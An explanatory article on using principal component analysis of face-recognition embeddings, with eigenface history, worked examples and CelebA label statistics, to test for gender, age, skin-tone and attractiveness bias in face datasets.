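# Principal-component pictures of learned face embeddings as a test for attribute bias in CelebA and similar datasets

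## What are eigenfaces, face embeddings and attribute bias?

A face embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network computes from a photograph of a face. Face recognition systems compare these lists instead of the photographs, and two pictures of the same person should give similar lists. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, finds the directions along which a collection of these lists varies most. Researchers can turn those directions into pictures and check them for signs that a model has learned gender, age, skin tone or perceived attractiveness from its training photographs. They often use photographs from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity pictures.

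The method is easiest to follow in its original form, where the numbers are simply the brightness values of pixels.

### Principal components of pixel images

The eigenface method starts with M greyscale photographs of faces, all the same size. A 128 by 128 pixel picture is a list of 16,384 brightness values, so it is one point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. The faces have to be aligned, with the eyes at the same place in every picture, because the method compares pixels position by position. If one face sits lower than another, the same pixel can fall on an eye in one picture and a cheek in the other, and the method counts the shift as a difference between the faces.

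Averaging the pictures pixel by pixel gives the mean face. Subtracting the mean face from picture n leaves xₙ, that picture's departure from the average. From these departures one forms the covariance matrix

C = (1/M) Σ xₙxₙᵀ

whose entries measure, for every pair of pixels, how far the two brighten and darken together. Now pick any direction v, scaled to length 1. The variance of the pictures along v is vᵀCv, and the first principal component is the direction that makes this number as large as possible. Gundersen, in *Principal Component Analysis*, a tutorial with full derivations, shows that the answer is an eigenvector of C, meaning a direction that C stretches without turning:

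Cv = λv

Any direction is a mixture of the eigenvectors, and the variance along it is a weighted average of their eigenvalues λ. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the variance is greatest along the eigenvector with the largest λ, which is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so ranking the eigenvectors by λ gives the components in order. A component's explained variance is its λ divided by the sum of all the λ's. A picture's component score is its position along the component, v·x.

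Suppose there are only two pixels, one on each cheek, each with variance 5, and with covariance 3 between them:

```
C = | 5  3 |
    | 3  5 |
```

Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), eight times the original vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), twice the original. The eigenvalues are therefore 8 and 2. The first component is (1, 1)/√2, and it accounts for 8/10, or 80%, of the variance, in which the two cheeks get lighter or darker together. The other 20% comes from one cheek brightening while the other darkens. A picture whose cheeks are 3 and 1 units brighter than the mean scores (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 on the first component and (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 on the second.

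The calculation uses no labels and doesn't identify what causes the variation it finds. Both cheeks could brighten together because of lighter skin, a stronger lamp or a longer exposure, and the matrix would be the same in each case. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, since (−1, −1)/√2 solves the same equation.

### The original eigenfaces

Sirovich and Kirby, two applied mathematicians at Brown University, were the first to treat faces this way. In *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces* (1987), they asked how few numbers could describe a face. They took 115 pictures of passing students and aligned the faces by eye, using a cross-hair through the pupils and the line of symmetry. Working mainly with pictures cropped to the eyes and nose, they found that about 40 component scores could reconstruct a face to within 3% error.

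A covariance matrix with 16,384 rows was too large for the computers of the day. Because 115 pictures can only vary in a limited number of ways, Sirovich and Kirby could get the same components from a matrix of 115 rows, one for each picture. The shortcut also shows that each component is a weighted sum of the photographs in the collection (after subtracting the mean), so variation that is missing from the collection cannot appear in the components.

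The students in this collection were mostly "smooth-skinned caucasian males". Sirovich and Kirby kept it narrow on purpose because they wanted to show that the method could work at all. They then tested three people from outside the collection. With 40 components, the error was 3.9% and 2.4% for two women, and 7.8% for a person photographed in deliberately bad light. They took the women's results as a sign that the cropped features hardly depend on gender, at least without makeup. Two faces are weak evidence for that, though bad lighting did raise the error more than a change of sex.

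Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, turned the description into a recognition system and named the components eigenfaces. Their program computed a new face's scores on these components and looked for the known person with the nearest scores. Many of their tests used seven eigenfaces computed from 16 pictures. They pointed out that identification needs fewer components than reconstruction because it does not require rebuilding the image accurately. Turk (2013), in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces*, recalls that the work began with a company that wanted a television set-top box to register who was watching. He also writes that eigenfaces could not distinguish a change of identity from a change of lighting, pose or expression, and he thought it was time to retire them as a recognition method.

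An eigenface has one value per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. Turk and Pentland described the result as "a sort of ghostly face", flat grey where the training faces agree and lighter or darker where they differ. The only adjustment is for negative values, which a screen cannot show. Sirovich and Kirby added a constant background to raise them above zero.

### From pixels to embeddings

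A face embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network produces at a layer near its end when given a photograph. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) studied embeddings from two widely used recognition models, FaceNet, which produces 128 numbers, and ArcFace, which produces 512. Principal component analysis works on these lists just as it does on pixels. We subtract the mean embedding, form the covariance matrix C and solve Cv = λv.

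A principal component of ArcFace embeddings is a list of 512 numbers. Unlike the values in an eigenface, none of them corresponds to a position in the image, so arranging them in a grid would not produce anything like a face. To see the component, researchers need a further step, such as using a second network to turn embeddings back into faces or lining up real photographs that score high and low on the component.

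The information in a face embedding depends on the task the network was trained to do. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) trained a network to tell apart about 8,000 people, with about twenty photographs of each, and added a penalty for the squared distance between embeddings of the same person. This kind of training favours features that differ between people and discourages features that change between photographs of the same person. Consistent with this, single units in the network's top layer varied with gender and race before it had received any attribute labels. The same layer was relatively weak on expressions, hats and sunglasses.

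Training for general image tasks, such as sorting objects, doesn't specifically teach a network to group photographs of the same person or separate those of different people. Liu and colleagues first trained a second network to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories of everyday objects, then adapted it to find faces in cluttered scenes.

An embedding can also be trained for reconstruction, as in an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from it. Every wrong pixel adds to the error, so the list uses some of its numbers for background and lighting, even when they are unrelated to the person. Principal component analysis on pixels is the simplest case, because the direction of greatest variance also gives the smallest squared reconstruction error, as Gundersen shows. The leading components of a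 reconstruction embedding should therefore reflect lighting and background more than those of a recognition embedding of the same photographs.

### CelebA

Liu and colleagues introduced CelebA in the same paper, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2015. According to the laboratory's page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people, all from the internet, and is open only to non-commercial research. Each person appears in about twenty images on average, so the images are far from independent of one another.

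Each CelebA image is labeled yes or no for 40 attributes. The list at TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes the dataset, includes hair (Blond_Hair, Bald), accessories (Eyeglasses, Wearing_Hat), Male, Young and Attractive. According to *Fairness GAN* (2018), fifty paid workers aged 20 to 30 from mainland China supplied the labels, so Male and Attractive record how a face looked to those workers rather than how the person pictured would describe themselves.

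No CelebA attribute records race, and only Pale_Skin concerns skin tone. A "no" on Pale_Skin covers everyone from slightly tanned to very dark. Park and He (2026) warn in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that Pale_Skin is not a validated measure of skin tone or racial identity. *Fairness GAN* created its own skin-tone labels by judging one photograph of each celebrity by hand and copying the label to that person's other photographs.

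### Three meanings of attribute bias

People who call CelebA biased can mean quite different things.

Attribute bias may mean uneven shares of an attribute. *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) puts the share of CelebA images labelled Male 8 percentage points from an even split, which means about 42%, since women are the majority. This imbalance may lead a generative model trained on CelebA to turn men into women more often than the reverse when it edits faces, according to *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023).

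Attribute bias can also mean that some attributes tend to occur together. The Attractive label is one percentage point away from an even split overall, but *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that in the training images, 67.91% of the faces not labelled Male have it, compared with 27.93% of those labelled Male.

This second meaning bears directly on principal components. Park and He find a correlation of −0.789 between Male and Wearing_Lipstick. If those two labels replace the two cheeks, each scaled to variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1.789 and 0.211. The first component then holds 89% of the variance and runs from men without lipstick to women with it. We can't tell from the calculation whether it is a gender component or a lipstick component. This example uses labels rather than embeddings, but an embedding that encodes both attributes can show the same mixture.

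The third meaning is unequal error rates between groups. The standard CelebA example is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of roughly 162,000 training images, or 0.85%, according to *Gradient Starvation* (2020). In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a model trained in the ordinary way to detect blond hair correctly classified 45% of blond men, although its average accuracy was above 90%. A training method that accounted for the groups raised the 45% to 80% on the same dataset. The gap therefore depends on the model and its training, even if the rarity of blond men contributes to it. Researchers still use CelebA to measure accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

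A principal component describes how embeddings vary. This variation can reflect uneven shares of attributes in the dataset and attributes that occur together. But a component does not measure whether a model's decisions are correct, so showing unequal errors requires further evidence.

### Encoding and using an attribute

A model encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from the model's embeddings. It uses the attribute if changing the attribute changes the model's output.

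Terhörst and colleagues tested whether FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings encode CelebA's labeled attributes. They trained a classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings and tested it on people who were not in its training data. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives accuracy on "yes" images and accuracy on "no" images equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
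|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Wearing_Hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Attractive | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| Pale_Skin | 76.0% | 71.9% |

Face embeddings retain surprisingly clear information about glasses and hats. Recognition training should remove such attributes, but it evidently weakens them less than expected.

The low score for Pale_Skin is harder to interpret. Terhörst and colleagues stress that a failed prediction does not prove that the embedding lacks the attribute, since the pattern may be too complex for the classifier or there may be too little data. Inconsistent labels would also lower the score. Even a successful prediction does not show that an attribute lies along a single principal component, because their classifier was a multi-layer network that used the whole embedding.

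These figures do not show whether a recognition system uses an attribute to match faces. A system may encode a hat and still match the same man with and without it. Testing for use would require changing only the hat and seeing whether the system's answer changes, but Terhörst and colleagues only read attributes and did not alter them. A good score also does not mean that the embedding encodes the attribute itself. On a second face dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, their classifier did well on the label "Attractive woman", which they explained by the label's high correlation with accessories.

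## How is a principal-component picture of a face embedding made?

What a component picture shows depends on choices made at two stages, first in computing the components and then in drawing them.

### From photographs to components

The analysis starts with a set of M photographs. The components describe how one model responds to these photographs, so they depend on both the photographs that trained the model and those chosen for the analysis. Kansy, Raël and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion*, analysed 70,000 portraits with several recognition models that other groups had already trained. If a component seems to follow age, the cause could be the training photographs, the 70,000 portraits or both. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to change one collection and keep the other fixed.

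Principal component analysis counts photographs, not people. Write tₙ for the embedding of photograph n and m for the mean of all the embeddings. If person p has nₚ photographs whose embeddings average to mₚ, the covariance matrix splits up by person:

C = Σₚ (nₚ/M) [ (mₚ − m)(mₚ − m)ᵀ + Wₚ ]

The first term in the brackets measures how far person p lies from the average. The second, Wₚ, is the covariance matrix of that person's own photographs, which differ in pose, lighting and expression. The factor nₚ/M multiplies both terms, so each person is weighted by their share of the photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild contains a little over 13,000 photographs of 5,749 people, and one person appears at least 500 times. That person gets about 3.8% of the weight, roughly 220 times what they would get if everyone had the same number of photographs.

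One remedy is to pick one photograph of each person at random. Every person then counts equally, though pose and lighting still vary between photographs. Another is to average each person's embeddings first, which removes most of Wₚ. In *Deep Face Decoder*, Križaj, Plesh and colleagues (2024) averaged embeddings of one person and turned the averages back into faces. The more embeddings they averaged, the more the face looked straight ahead with a neutral expression and even lighting. Averaging suits a study of how people differ, but it would hide a component for smiling. A third remedy is to keep all the photographs and weight each one by 1/nₚ.

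The next step is to align and crop the faces as the model requires. MMLAB distributes an aligned and cropped version of CelebA, with five landmark positions per face, but a given recognition model may need a different crop. Misalignment affects embeddings less than pixels, though how much less depends on the network. Križaj and colleagues tested two recognition networks, the older VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, on pairs of photographs of the same person. When they shrank one photograph in each pair to half its size, the share of pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1% fell from 79.2% to 31.4% for VGG-16, and from 99.3% to 88.9% for ResNet-50. If the faces in a collection vary in size, a leading VGG-16 component may well show face size and nothing about the people. A component also can't show hair length directly if the crop has removed the hair.

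The next step is to choose the layer that supplies the embedding. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, estimated how much information different layers of two recognition networks hold about identity, age, sex and head angle. They trained a second network to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much knowing a layer's output tells about an attribute. Early layers held a lot of information about sex and head angle and little about identity. The final layer held a lot about identity and the least about sex and head angle. In one of the networks, the estimate for head angle fell from 1.48 in a middle layer to 1.23 in the last pooling layer (which averages over positions in the image) and 0.59 in the final layer.

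Components from the pooling layer will therefore probably show more head turning than components from the final layer. But when Dhar and colleagues predicted the angle with linear regression, the error barely changed between the two layers, from 11.57 to 11.65 degrees. So the final layer probably still has a linear direction for head angle, even if that direction accounts for less of the variance there. The number for age stayed high in the final layer, but this is harder to interpret. Most people in the test set were photographed only over a short period, so their identity was already a good guide to their age.

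Whether to scale each embedding to length 1 depends on how the model compares faces. Many systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which ignores length. Two embeddings that point the same way but have lengths 10 and 20 are identical under cosine similarity, but principal component analysis on the unscaled embeddings would treat them as 10 units apart, and a leading component could describe length. After scaling, the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so distance depends only on the angle, as cosine similarity does. The total variance is then 1 − |m|², where m is the mean of the scaled embeddings, so it can't exceed 1. If the model's matching rule uses length, however, scaling removes information used in matching.

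Some researchers also standardise the embedding, dividing each of its numbers by that number's standard deviation. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a method for removing attributes such as gender from stored embeddings, scales embeddings to length 1 and then standardises every number before computing components. Standardising can change the components. For example, if two numbers in the embedding have variances 9 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the first component without standardising is about (0.98, 0.18), which is nearly the first number alone, and it holds 93% of the variance. With standardising, it is (1, 1)/√2 and holds 75%. Both results are valid, but the unstandardised version keeps the distances that the recognition system uses, which makes it the more natural default for studying that system. Anyone who standardises has to undo the scaling before drawing,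 by multiplying each entry of the component by the matching standard deviation.

The next step is to centre the embeddings by subtracting the mean m from each one, which gives xₙ = tₙ − m. Without centring, the direction that captures most of the sum of squares can point from zero towards the average face. The centred embeddings should not be scaled to length 1 again, because that would put ordinary and unusual faces at the same distance from the mean.

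Finally, stack the centred embeddings as the rows of a matrix X, with one row per photograph, and compute its singular value decomposition:

X = U D Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components. D is a diagonal matrix of singular values in descending order, and the variance along component i is Dᵢ²/M. The component scores are the entries of XV. This gives the same components as the eigenvectors of C, since XᵀX/M = C, but it doesn't require forming C. In Python's NumPy library, with the embeddings in an array T, the calculation is short:

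```
T = T / np.linalg.norm(T, axis=1, keepdims=True)   # unit length
m = T.mean(axis=0)
X = T - m                                          # centre
U, D, Vt = np.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
share = D**2 / np.sum(D**2)                        # explained variance
V = Vt[:k].T                                       # keep k components
scores = X @ V
```

At 512 numbers per face, all of CelebA comes to about 104 million numbers, which an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Incremental versions of principal component analysis handle larger sets by reading the data in batches. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues used one in *GANSpace* for a million samples from an image generator.

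The first ten components are the same whether k is ten or a hundred, but k determines which directions a researcher examines and how much of each face's embedding remains if the rest are dropped. Judging by eye, Kansy and colleagues could keep 64 components of FaceNet embeddings without changing the apparent person, whereas embeddings from another model, AdaFace, needed all 512. An attribute missing from the first three components may therefore still be in the embedding.

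### Four ways to draw a component

The simplest picture has two rows of photographs from the dataset, one with the highest scores sₙ = v·xₙ and one with the lowest. It uses no decoder, so every detail comes from a real photograph. However, the two rows show only extremes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 100 of CelebA's 202,599 images all lie more than about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, where odd poses and faulty crops may collect. Additional rows from the middle of the range can show more typical photographs. One celebrity can also fill much of a row, so it helps to allow only one photograph per person.

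A viewer tends to name the most familiar thing that the photographs in a row have in common. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) use a check that can also be applied to component pictures. They look for features in face embeddings that match concepts such as "wearing a baseball hat". For each candidate feature, they take the images that activate it most strongly, compute the share that an image classifier assigns to the concept, and discard the feature if the share is low. With CelebA one can count the labels directly, but the share needs to be compared with the share in the whole dataset. If 42 of the top 100 images are labelled Male, for example, the row has the same proportion of men as CelebA.

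A scatter plot shows all the photographs at once. Each photograph becomes a point whose coordinates are its scores on two components, and its colour gives an attribute. The two axes need the same units, or else the plot will make a weak component look as wide as a strong one. A useful number to print beside it is the difference between the group means in standard deviations of the score:

d = (mean score of "yes" images − mean score of "no" images) / √λ

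A scatter plot of ArcFace embeddings shows only two of 512 dimensions, so groups that overlap completely in the plot may be separate on another component, such as the twelfth. The attribute used to colour the points also affects how people interpret the plot. Male and Wearing_Lipstick are so strongly correlated in CelebA that colouring by either one would give much the same plot with the colours swapped, and someone who sees only one version has no reason to suspect that the other label would fit about as well.

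The third drawing is an average image weighted by score, and it comes closest to the original eigenface. Let Iₙ be the aligned photograph n and Ī the plain average of all the photographs. The picture for a score s is

I(s) = Ī + s · Σ sₙ(Iₙ − Ī) / Σ sₙ²

This is a separate linear regression for each pixel, which predicts the pixel's brightness from the component score. Setting s to plus and minus two standard deviations gives a pair of faces to compare. If the components had come from raw pixels, the numerator would be M·Cv = Mλv and the denominator would be Mλ, so the fraction would equal v. I(s) would then be exactly the mean face plus s times the eigenface.

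With embeddings the fraction has a looser meaning, because the scores come from the network while the brightness values come from the photographs. The picture shows everything in the image that correlates with the score, even if the network didn't use it. Suppose women in a collection more often stand in front of pale backdrops. A component that separates women from men would then produce a paler background at one end, even if the embedding contained no information about backgrounds. The averages are also blurry, especially for features that don't occupy a fixed place in the frame, such as the outline of the hair.

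A traversal changes one face instead of comparing many. It starts from an embedding t, moves it along the component, and passes the result to a decoder:

t′ = t + αv

Repeating this for several values of α gives a strip of faces. It makes sense to measure α in units of the component's standard deviation, √λ, because a step of the same absolute size may be ordinary along one component and extreme along another. Kansy and colleagues instead scaled their steps to the length of the embedding so that they could compare models. They warn that large steps leave the range of plausible embeddings and can cause artefacts.

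If the model uses embeddings of length 1, t′ no longer has the right length. Todorov and colleagues divide by the new length to bring it back:

t′ = (t + αv) / |t + αv|

If the component holds 5% of a total variance of 0.9, its standard deviation is √0.045 ≈ 0.21. A step of two standard deviations at right angles to t gives an embedding that is still close to the original, with a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + 0.42²) ≈ 0.92. A step of α = 1, which is nearly five standard deviations, would lower the similarity to 0.71, and the decoder may not have been trained on any embedding like the result.

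The faces in a traversal also depend on the decoder. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026), decoded faces matched the originals on 76–83% of seven attributes, such as eyeglasses and beard, compared with 58–63% for unrelated faces. Because a decoded face can differ from its original, the decoded t′ should be compared with the decoded t, not with the original photograph. Todorov and colleagues use two separately trained decoders for one of their models, because a change that appears in both is less likely to come from the decoder. Each strip also starts from a single face, and the same step may look different on another face.

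### Changing one part of the face at a time

If a component combines attributes that occur together in the photographs, none of the four drawing methods can separate them. *PCA-VAE* (2026) gives an example from an image autoencoder. Moving a face one way along its eighth component tended to add a smile and more feminine features, while moving it the other way tended to add a sad expression and more masculine features.

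Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, dealt with this by making their own photographs. They began with 184 frontal portraits of sibling pairs, taken against a plain background under diffuse light, and kept 163 after removing duplicates and problem images. A program marked 68 landmarks on each face, which outlined three regions: the eyes, the nose, and the lower face with the mouth and chin.

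For each region they then mixed the portraits. They took, say, the nose from person k and blended it into the face of person m, softening the edges so that the patch joined its surroundings. Outside the region, every picture built on face m has the same pixels. Using every ordered pair of different portraits would give 163 × 162 = 26,406 pictures per region. A recognition model turned each picture into an embedding tₘₖ, and Plesh and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the embeddings built on the same face:

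xₘₖ = tₘₖ − μₘ, where μₘ = (1/(N − 1)) Σₖ tₘₖ

Here N is the number of portraits. Principal component analysis on all the xₘₖ together then gave the components for that region.

The simplest case shows why this should work. In that case, the face and the nose make separate contributions that add up, so that tₘₖ = fₘ + rₖ. Every embedding built on face m contains the same fₘ, and so does their mean. Subtracting the mean therefore removes fₘ and leaves rₖ minus an average of the r's, which varies only with the nose.

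Suppose that in ordinary photographs, nose length and eyebrow thickness each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because both differ between men and women, and that the model encodes them along two perpendicular directions. The first component then mixes the two attributes equally, as with Male and Wearing_Lipstick. In the blended pictures, each face receives long and short noses while its eyebrows stay the same. The subtraction therefore removes the eyebrow variance, and with it the correlation, so the first component is nose length alone. The same decomposition gives different results because Plesh and colleagues chose which noses went with which eyebrows in the blended pictures, whereas the pairings in ordinary photographs come from the population.

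Plesh and colleagues tried this on three recognition models. VGG16-Softmax and ResNet-Softmax are the VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks that Križaj and colleagues had tested, both trained on the large VGGFace2 collection. ResNet-ArcFace has 32 layers and was trained on a different collection with the ArcFace method, which increases the angles between the embeddings of different people. To see the components, Plesh and colleagues took one police portrait, moved its embedding along each component and decoded the result with the Deep Face Decoder. Križaj and colleagues had trained this decoder to match the original photograph's pixels, edges and network features. They left out adversarial training, which uses a second network to make images more realistic, because it can introduce distortions that look convincing.

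The leading directions looked similar in all three models:

| Region | Largest variance | Next two directions described |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | Length | Prominence of the bridge, width |
| Eyes | Sunken or shadowed eyes | Eyebrow thickness, iris colour |
| Lower face | Facial hair | Cheekbones, distance from nose to mouth |

The changes stayed largely within the chosen region, though less so for ResNet-ArcFace. Plesh and colleagues found it worrying that the first component for the lower face was facial hair, since people can shave, and they suggested that this might contribute to unequal errors between demographic groups. In their supplement's captions, they describe the first component in each region as probably the most important for matching faces. They inferred this from its variance, and their pictures don't show whether a change along the component alters a match.

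The names in the table are also subjective. Plesh and colleagues chose them by looking at the decoded faces, and they displayed every result on the same portrait. "Sunken or shadowed" is hard to interpret, for example, because deep eye sockets, eye make-up and overhead lighting can all darken the same patch of skin. The names would be more convincing if independent viewers chose the same ones for traversals of many different faces.

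Blending removes the correlation between a region and the rest of the face, but not the correlations within the region. Moustaches and lipstick rarely appear on the same lower face, for example, so they can still share a component. Gender, age and skin tone are spread across the whole face, so no single region captures them fully. If the effect of a nose depends on the face around it, their contributions aren't additive, and subtracting the mean leaves some of the surrounding face's contribution behind.

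Plesh and colleagues also used labels to find directions, working with laboratory photographs that had controlled variation in pose, lighting and expression. They averaged the embeddings for each of five head angles from −30 to 30 degrees and plotted the averages in two dimensions, preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. The five points formed a horseshoe in all three models. A traversal along a single component moves in a straight line, so it can follow a turning head only part of the way.

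### t-SNE and UMAP plots

Many papers show face embeddings as a map of coloured clusters made with t-SNE or UMAP. These look like scatter plots of component scores, but the calculation behind them is quite different. t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives every pair of photographs a number pᵢⱼ that is large if their embeddings are close neighbours and almost zero otherwise. It then scatters the photographs as points on a plane, computes a similar number qᵢⱼ from the distances there, and moves the points around to make

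Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

as small as possible. UMAP, short for uniform manifold approximation and projection, links each embedding to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that linked ones lie close together and others lie apart.

The axes of such a map are not principal components. The sum above depends only on distances between points, so turning the whole map by 90 degrees leaves the sum unchanged, and "left to right" has no fixed meaning. The horizontal axis has no corresponding direction v to add to an embedding in a traversal, and no eigenvalue that would give its share of the variance.

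Distances between clusters don't measure variance either. pᵢⱼ is close to zero both for photographs that are fairly different and for those that are extremely different, so the sum hardly changes if their clusters move further apart. The sizes of the clusters are also unreliable, because t-SNE adjusts how close neighbours must be to the local density, which spreads out dense groups and shrinks loose ones. If men and women form two clusters with a wide gap, the map shows that most photographs have neighbours of the same gender. In a scatter plot of component scores, by contrast, a gap of two units along an axis means that the embeddings differ by two units along that component.

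## What biases does CelebA have by its labels and by direct measurement?

Both CelebA's labels and measurements of skin colour in its photographs give a good idea of what the principal components of its embeddings should show. Neither depends on those components, so researchers can use them to check a principal-component picture.

### Shares and correlations of the labels

| Label | Share of photographs | Correlations with the other labels |
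|---|---|---|
| Young | 74.0% | Heavy_Makeup 0.243 |
| Attractive | 55.7% | Male −0.39, Pale_Skin about 0.1 |
| Male | 44.3% | Heavy_Makeup −0.667, Attractive −0.39, Pale_Skin about −0.1 |
| Heavy_Makeup | 39.5% | Male −0.667, Young 0.243 |
| Pale_Skin | 4.9% | Attractive about 0.1, Male about −0.1 |

The shares are calculated from counts that Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) published for 10,136 CelebA photographs in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. They selected photographs that came in duplicate pairs, so the shares differ a little from those of the whole dataset, where about 51% of images are labeled Attractive and 42% Male.

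The correlations with Heavy_Makeup come from Park and He, who calculated them over the whole dataset. The correlation between Attractive and Male follows from the shares of men and women with the Attractive label in the training images:

r = (0.279 − 0.679) × √(0.42 × 0.58) / √(0.51 × 0.49) ≈ −0.39

"Women" here means faces without the Male label. The two figures for Pale_Skin are rough estimates calculated from the standard errors of a regression by Park and He.

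A yes-or-no label that applies to a share p of the images has variance p(1 − p), which is about 0.24 for Male and 0.05 for Pale_Skin. Pale skin should therefore account for much less of the variance in the embeddings than gender does, unless it shifts an embedding much further.

Park and He also sorted 39 of the labels into groups, leaving out Attractive. They turned each correlation r into a dissimilarity, (1 − r)/2, which is 0 for labels that always occur together and 1 for exact opposites. Starting with every label on its own, they repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average dissimilarity. They chose seven groups because splitting them further brought little improvement, though this choice is partly a matter of judgement.

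Two of the groups hold 30 of the 39 labels. One has 16, including Heavy_Makeup, Wearing_Lipstick, Wearing_Earrings, Wavy_Hair, Smiling, No_Beard and Young. The other has 14, including Male, Mustache, Bald, Gray_Hair, Eyeglasses, Chubby, Double_Chin and Wearing_Necktie. Pale_Skin and Wearing_Hat each form a single-label group. Correlated attributes tend to share a component, so if an embedding encodes these labels, a leading component would probably run from young women in make-up to older men with facial hair.

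The attributes in the make-up group don't all correlate strongly with each other, though. Heavy_Makeup correlates with Wearing_Lipstick at 0.802, and Smiling with High_Cheekbones at 0.683, but Young is almost uncorrelated with Smiling. Smiling could easily have its own component.

### Who gets the label Attractive?

Böhlen, Chandola and Salunkhe (2017), in *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?*, learned how CelebA was labelled from emails with its first author. Fifty young workers in mainland China had three months to label celebrities whose looks mostly followed Western fashions. Böhlen and colleagues estimated the pace at about 50 decisions a minute and thought errors unsurprising under such pressure.

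That pace is probably an arithmetic error. Dividing 202,599 images among 50 people gives about 4,050 each, or 45 a day over 90 eight-hour days. At 40 labels per image, this is roughly four labels a minute. Haste is therefore a weaker explanation for bad labels than it first seems, although the pace would be higher if several people judged each image.

CelebA's Attractive label is related to its other labels. Its correlation with Male is −0.39, and Park and He trained a model to predict it from the other 39 labels, without using the photographs. The model, built with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, was right on 79% of 40,520 test images, whereas always answering "yes" would have been right on 51%. These results contradict Böhlen and colleagues, who concluded from a map of which labels occur together that Attractive is largely independent of the others.

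Park and He used SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from the individual labels. Young, Wearing_Lipstick, Heavy_Makeup, Smiling and Oval_Face generally raised the predicted chance of Attractive. Male, Chubby, Double_Chin, Eyeglasses, Big_Nose, Gray_Hair and Receding_Hairline lowered it.

Some of these effects changed in models trained separately on women and men. Smiling, Wearing_Lipstick and Oval_Face helped women and hurt men. Chubby counted against women but was neutral or slightly positive for men. SHAP compares each prediction with the average for its own model, so these results describe differences among women and among men, not what would happen if the same face changed gender.

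Park and He then asked whether looking older or more masculine lowers the odds of being labeled Attractive more for women than for men. They assigned each photograph to the label group in which it had the largest share of the labels. For example, a face with eight of the sixteen make-up labels has a 50% share of that group. They then fitted a logistic regression for the odds of the Attractive label, with separate effects for women and men in each group.

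| Group of labels | Women labelled Attractive | Men labelled Attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up and youth | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Facial hair and ageing | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Pale_Skin | 77.9% | 49.7% |

The odds of having the Attractive label fall by a factor of 47 for women and 3.6 for men between the make-up group and the facial-hair group. The facial-hair group is the only one of the seven groups in which men have the label more often than women.

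The estimate of this gap is based on very little data. The coefficient and standard error for women in the facial-hair group are consistent with a count of 119 photographs, seven of them labeled Attractive. Since CelebA has about twenty photographs per person, these may show a few dozen women or fewer. The ratio between the two penalties is 13, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 28, but this interval is probably too narrow because it treats every photograph as independent.

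Leaving Male out of the grouping did not solve the problem. Only 255 of the 21,030 photographs in the new facial-hair group showed women, although the penalty was still larger for women. The women and men in the group may have different labels, such as glasses and a double chin for women and a beard for men.

Part of the asymmetry also comes from the choice of comparison group. The rate for men in the make-up group starts at only 28.4%, so it has less room to fall. In the group for Brown_Hair and Bangs, the rate is higher for men, at about 40%, and lower for women, at about 60%.

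The method of assigning photographs also favours groups with few labels. A brown-haired man with six of the fourteen facial-hair labels, or 43%, is assigned to the Brown_Hair and Bangs group because brown hair alone gives him half of its two labels. The groups therefore don't contain everyone who looks the way their labels suggest. The direction of the double standard seems believable, especially since the separate SHAP models show the same direction for body size, but the factor of 13 isn't a reliable measure of its size.

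Park and He trained an image classifier to predict the Attractive label from CelebA's photographs. They retrained only the last layer of ResNet-18, a network already trained on everyday objects. Accuracy was 81% for young women, 77% for young men, 80% for older women and 92% for older men.

The high accuracy for older men is misleading, because few of them are labeled Attractive and a model can score well by answering "no". Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks Attractive faces above the others, was 0.95 for young women and 0.40 for older men. But having few Attractive labels also lowers average precision, since a random ranking scores about the share of faces with that label. The difference doesn't prove that the model ranks older men worse.

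Park and He used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most affect a network's output, on the 64 highest-scoring faces in each group. It highlighted the centre of the face, around the nose and mouth, for young women and mainly the upper forehead for older men. The forehead result could reflect hair, the hairline or wrinkles. The maps are too coarse to tell these apart because the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 divides the photograph into only 7 by 7 cells.

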